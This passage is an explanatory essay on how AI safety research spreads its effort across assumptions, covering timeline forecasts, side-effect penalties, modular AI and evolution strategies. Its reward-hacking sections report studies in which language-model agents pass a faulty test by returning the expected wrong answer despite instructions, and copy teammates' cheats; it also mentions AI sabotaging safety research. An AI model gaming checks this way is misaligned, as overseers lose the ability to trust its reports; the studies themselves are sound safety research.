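Google DeepMind's plan is compatible with a portfolio approach if the portfolio covers the whole field's research. A company that might build very capable AI within a few years needs methods it can use on its own systems, and its staff know those systems better than outsiders do. Shah and colleagues say their focus is appropriate for such a company's main approach, but that slower research, such as MIRI's work on agent foundations, is also worth funding.

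But other laboratories have similar reasons to make the same bet. If they do, someone else has to fund the alternatives, and some evidence suggests that those have not kept pace with the rest of safety research. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, mainly to study how the field treats racial harm. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Over the same period, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%.

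These percentages imply about six papers on agent foundations in 2020 and eight in 2025, while safety papers as a whole rose from about 35 to nearly 1,300. Agent foundations therefore got almost none of the growth. The count leaves out papers published outside these conferences, which could be much of the theoretical work. Still, when returns diminish, a field that grows more than thirtyfold should usually put more people on research that relies on less likely assumptions. There could be a good reason not to, such as new evidence against those assumptions or a lack of promising theoretical problems.

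### Preparing for several possible dates

Krakovna's 2017 post was about what kind of AI to expect. In a talk the same year, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute applied portfolio thinking to when it would arrive. He described four scenarios for the arrival of radically transformative AI, each of which favours different work:

| Time until arrival | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Under 10 years | Action by people already in a position to help, since there is no time to train for a new career |
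| 10 to 25 years | Building careers, networks and academic fields |
| 25 to 60 years | Solid foundations for technical safety and for governance |
| Over 60 years | Broad institutions that help later generations deal with problems nobody can foresee |

Cotton-Barratt rejected doing only what seems useful on every timeline, because people notice some of the best opportunities only when they think about a particular scenario. He also thought it was a mistake to prepare only for the most likely date, because leverage matters too, meaning the difference a year of work would make if a given scenario came true. A small chance of imminent AI may deserve a lot of attention from someone at a leading laboratory but very little from a first-year student.

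He recommended that the community discuss the probabilities, the leverage and how quickly returns diminish, and that each person then look for what is missing. Most projects should focus on one main scenario but avoid doing damage in the others. He gave the example of a campaign announcing that AI will definitely arrive in five years. If it took 25 years, people would have stopped listening long before.

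This approach addresses a question Krakovna left open, since it gives reasons to put more effort into one scenario than another. It also needs estimates of when AI will arrive, which vary enormously.

### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2050

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecast dates much closer in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The group roughly defines this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

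Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the details. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been gaining points on a combined set of tests 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. In August, even the boldest forecaster in the group had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

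The figure is uncertain. METR called the 80% a guess, and the public version omits its evidence that faster growth in training computation could not explain the change. When METR estimated the tests' difficulty in other ways, the total speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With the same 80% share, the AI-driven part would be about 1.1 to 2.5 times. The low end would give little reason to bring the dates forward.

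A much larger panel expected a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May, before METR's study. It covered forecasts of a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median date among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

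Part of the gap comes from the different milestones. An AI researcher that works only inside one company, at great expense, could arrive years before a cheap product that outperforms people in law, accounting and everything else. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone requires better performance than the panel's, although it has no limit on cost, so definitions alone probably don't explain the disagreement. The panel may have been slow to react to recent progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

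Different forecasts can change which research looks best. Suppose a quick method has a 10% chance of working whenever AI arrives, while a theoretical programme has a 30% chance but needs until 2039. The theory is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-three chance that AI arrives after 2039. By the panel's figures, that chance is roughly 80%, so the theory is clearly better. But someone who gives AI a 65% chance of beating top experts before 2028 has at most 35% left for all later dates. For that person, the theory could barely match the quick method, even if AI that didn't arrive before 2028 was certain to arrive after 2039.

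Forecasts also change faster than research programmes can. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, all but one of the forecasters it tracks kept their AGI dates or moved them later during 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A theorist who changed fields after each revision would finish very little. Funders therefore have a reason to keep slow projects going on a small scale even when short timelines are popular.

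### What a fast takeoff would change

The speed of takeoff matters separately from the date it begins. If AI improves very quickly but in step with its inputs, tests on one generation still provide useful evidence about the next. People have less time to act on the results, which favours preparing safeguards in advance and automating some of the safety work. If abilities jump well ahead of the inputs, tests on existing systems become a poor guide to later ones. That would strengthen the case for the kind of theory Soares and Fallenstein wanted, which does not depend on a machine behaving well in tests.

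A fast takeoff could also bring the paradigm change that worried Gauthier. Shah and colleagues expect AIs that do research to work much as human researchers do for the foreseeable future. But if these AIs did decades of research in a few years, they might replace today's techniques in that time. MIRI's 2016 agenda was for AI that arrives early and has a familiar design. If everyone in the field planned only for that combination, nobody would be preparing for AI that arrives early and works differently.

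The same speed might help with theoretical research that progresses slowly, since AI systems could take much less time to finish a programme that would take people ten years. The results would be useful only if people could trust them. Shah and colleagues warn that a badly aligned AI might sabotage safety research, and that new research can be hard to verify. Theorists could therefore do valuable work even if advanced AI arrives soon, by finding ways for people to check the research that AI systems produce.

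## Has later research filled the gaps she named?

Researchers have since worked on every item on Krakovna's list of neglected assumptions, but very unevenly. They now routinely run experiments on reward hacking, but have run only a few small safety tests on the less common training algorithms.

### A measure of side effects

Krakovna worked on one of the gaps herself. Ten months after asking for a more formal account of side effects, she and four DeepMind colleagues released the first version of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). As in Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the agent's score is its task reward minus a weighted penalty, *β* × *d*, where *β* is the weight and *d* measures how far the world is from some baseline state. An agent told to make an omelette will still break eggs because the reward outweighs the penalty,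 but an agent crossing a room will walk around a vase because smashing it would save only a few steps.

The choice of baseline strongly affects how the agent behaves. If the baseline is the world as the agent first found it, and a dish of sushi is moving along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, the agent incurs a penalty when the customer eats the sushi, so it takes the dish off the belt. Amodei and colleagues had already noticed this flaw. The baseline could instead be the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, which is roughly what Armstrong and Levinstein used. With that baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of the belt puts it back to be smashed after collecting the reward, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

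Krakovna and her colleagues preferred to compare the world with a baseline in which the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the intact vase becomes part of the baseline, and breaking it brings no benefit. To catch delayed harm, the method also projects both versions forward, assuming the agent does nothing more.

Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to every possible state *s*:

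*d* = (1/|S|) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states, and *R*(*x*; *y*) runs from 0 to 1 according to how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*. If a route of any length counts as full access, an action that puts 5 of 100 states out of reach costs 0.05, and one that puts 60 out of reach costs 0.60. A simpler measure asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It charges the maximum for any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one.

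In tests on small grid worlds, relative reachability with the step-by-step baseline avoided all these problems. Krakovna and her colleagues did not claim a complete solution, since there could be bad incentives they had not thought of. The formula gives every state equal weight, so it measures lost options but not how much anyone would mind losing them. It also requires comparing all possible states, which is practical only in a tiny world. It is the kind of precise definition Krakovna had asked for, but it only approximates what people mean by a side effect.

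### Experiments on reward hacking

Krakovna had wanted research on reward hacking to involve less theory and more testing. Later in 2017 she, Jan Leike and other DeepMind researchers released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles for reinforcement learning agents. Several of the puzzles have a hidden score that measures how well the agent does what the designers want, separate from the reward the agent sees. In 2018 Krakovna also began a public list of cases in which AI systems had gamed their objectives.

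Researchers still use the puzzles, though they were made for an earlier kind of agent. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted them to text and gave them to language models without explaining the goal. In one puzzle, the shortest path runs through a forbidden area, and a supervisor is only sometimes present. GPT-5-mini took the shortest path whether or not the supervisor was there, averaging 28.1 on the visible reward but 13.4 on the hidden score. That could be because nobody had told the model that the area was off limits. More worryingly, when the researchers trained smaller models on the visible reward, it went up while the hidden score failed to improve and sometimes fell.

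Çağatan and Zhao think this happened because the models were fairly competent from the start, so they settled into a rewarding routine before discovering the safe one. The agents of 2017 usually started from nothing. The old problem therefore reappeared in a new kind of system partly for a new reason, which fits another of Krakovna's neglected assumptions, that future AI would have a medium degree of similarity to the systems of her time.

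*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking as a former "theoretical curiosity" that now poses serious risks. In one of the largest experimental studies, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission marked as accepted or rejected.

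Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. In the first round, then, a hint about how the work would be marked mattered more than having teammates.

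Agents were much more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate cheat. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see six neighbours' unlabelled code. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

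The study shows that cheating can spread between agents, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold for related models or other tasks. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

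### Modular AI and teams of agents

Krakovna named Eric Drexler as almost the only person working on the safety of modular AI. Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, later published his account in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He thought researchers had been too quick to picture advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals, and suggested looking at how people produce AI systems and what they use them for, which is mostly particular tasks.

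He outlined the argument in a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). AI research and development is a collection of tasks. As developers automate them, the technology improves faster, which makes further automation easier. The end point is a range of services that can do everything people can do, including develop new services. For Drexler, that last ability amounts to general intelligence. No single service has to be able to do everything, because the system can develop a new one when someone needs it.

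Lee (2021) explains in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* that each service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources and time. A translation service would translate a document and stop. It could translate better than any person and still have no reason to seek power. Drexler did not rule out agents with broader goals, but he saw them as one product among many and did not think progress required them.

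People may still build open-ended agents anyway. Someone who wants to make money with little effort may well prefer an agent that can simply be told to do that over a collection of services that each need directing. Drexler called his model mostly descriptive and only partly a recommendation, so strong demand for open-ended agents would count against it.

In 2023 he judged that the model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. It fits less well for modularity in Krakovna's sense, which requires separately trained parts. AI agents on a team may divide up the work but all be copies of one general-purpose model, as in most of Vaid's experiments. Copies are likely to share weaknesses, so they are less useful for checking each other.

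One of Vaid's experiments tested such a check. A copy of the model reviewed the other agents' code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the other agents could still read the rejected code, and 59 of the 172 who then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though nearly all of the cheats were marked as rejected.

After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading. Given these results, Krakovna's hope that some parts of a system could police others looks reasonable, provided designers also control what the parts can see of each other's work.

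### Training with evolution strategies

Evolution strategies were Krakovna's example of a less popular algorithm that someone ought to study for safety. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to train language models with billions of adjustable numbers. They made 30 copies of a model, added random noise to every number in each copy and scored the copies on a task. Then they moved the original model towards the noise that had scored well:

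θ_new = θ_old + α × (1/N) × Σ *Zₙεₙ*

θ stands for the model's numbers, *εₙ* for the noise in copy *n*, and *Zₙ* for how far that copy's score was above or below average. N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. On an arithmetic puzzle, this raised the accuracy of seven models by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the best of the reinforcement learning methods they tried.

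Qiu and colleagues also ran a small comparison of reward hacking, in which they rewarded a model only for giving short answers. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for drifting away from the original model. Evolution strategies never did this, even with no penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking because they reward the average performance of many slightly altered models, so a trick that works for only one exact set of parameters scores badly. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model on one task, with four runs per setting.

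Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results for evolution strategies in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. Reinforcement learning did better in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by three or four points but once by 22. Models trained with evolution strategies also lost earlier abilities. In one run, accuracy on an older task kept falling after the model had stopped improving at the new one, and ended about 10% below its best. Evolution strategies had changed the model's weights about a thousand times as much as reinforcement learning did. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests might also fade this way, though Abdi and colleagues did not test that.

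A possible remedy is to pull the model back towards its starting point at every step. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tried this on VibeThinker-3B, a small model tuned for reasoning. They trained it on 30 requests, rewarding it for refusing the harmful half and helping with the rest. They also gave it safety instructions during training, but not during the test. The share of unsafe responses to 200 other harmful requests fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while its score on a mathematics test barely changed. Without the pull towards the starting point, the share was 13.8%, too close to the original to count as a clear improvement.

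Latif and colleagues trained each version only once and used the same AI judge for training and testing. They had also checked earlier trial versions on the test requests. Reinforcement learning left the unsafe share at 15.2%, but it used different training data and a different budget, so the comparison does not show which algorithm is safer. They also used evolution strategies to repair a model, whereas Krakovna wanted to know whether systems built with unusual algorithms have unusual safety problems. The short-answer experiment is closer to her question.

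### Where the effort goes

The last item on her list was the balance between defining a concept directly and learning it from data. Many developers now do both. They write a long description of how a model should behave, often called a constitution or model specification, and train the model to follow it. In its review of technical AI safety from December 2024 to November 2025, Arb Research points out that the document also gives people a standard for measuring misbehaviour. That is close to the use Krakovna saw for direct definitions, but these documents use ordinary language, so they leave open what a word like "harm" covers.

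The same review offers a rough picture of how the field divides its work. It lists papers and posts under each research agenda, some under more than one:

| Research agenda | Listed outputs |
|---|---|
| Attacking current models to see how they fail | 57 |
| Breaking down a model's internal activity into understandable features | 44 |
| Theory and tools for aligning several AIs at once | 24 |
| Getting useful work safely from models that may be hostile | 22 |
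| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Methods meant to survive a change of computing substrate | 7 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 5 |

The bottom three rows cover the research that most clearly bets on alternatives to simply testing and adjusting today's models. Guaranteed-safe AI aims to build systems whose outputs provably meet a formal safety specification. The work on substrates starts from a worry much like Gauthier's, that methods for reading and steering a model's internal activity would not transfer if later AI ran on, for example, brain-like hardware. The figure for agent foundations is close to the eight or so conference papers that Silva's count implied for 2025, although the two counts define the subject differently.

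The table probably understates how much of the field is concentrated on current models, because company teams do a lot of work that they never publish. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting existing models by training on their outputs, but it lists only 18 research outputs under the two headings for doing this during and after a model's initial training. Its web entry on *Guaranteed-Safe AI* estimates that 10 to 100 people work in that area.

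The review also says iterative alignment assumes that language models might develop into general AI without becoming very dangerous on the way, that progress will be fairly smooth, that models will not form hidden objectives of their own, and that they will find it hard to deceive people without practice. The staff need not all share these assumptions, but a false one could undermine the work of several hundred people at once, which is the situation Krakovna wanted the field to avoid.

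These numbers don't measure the quality or value of the research, and one good theoretical paper could matter more than fifty attacks on current models. The review was also done quickly by its own account, with about two hours spent on each entry. A commenter found that three titles in its entry on neglected approaches matched no real paper or post. A language model had apparently invented them, although the links were correct.

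### Did the post influence this work?

Krakovna's own research on side effects is the clearest continuation of her 2017 post. Other researchers give different reasons for their work. Qiu and colleagues wanted a method that needs less memory and works on more models than reinforcement learning. Vaid was responding to the rapid spread of agent teams. Drexler was working on modular AI before Krakovna called for more of it. Çağatan and Zhao do cite Krakovna, but they cite work published in 2020 as evidence that reward hacking occurs in many environments and algorithms.

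Others have also argued for variety. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* accepts that early safety research had to concentrate on particular designs and levels of ability, but argues that a maturing field should examine a broader range. The neglected-approaches agenda in Arb Research's review, associated with the company AE Studio, looks for promising ideas that others have overlooked. Its selection rule is narrower than Krakovna's because it favours methods that make AI more capable as well as safer. An idea that relied on an unusual assumption about future AI and did not improve today's models would satisfy Krakovna's rule but probably not the agenda's.
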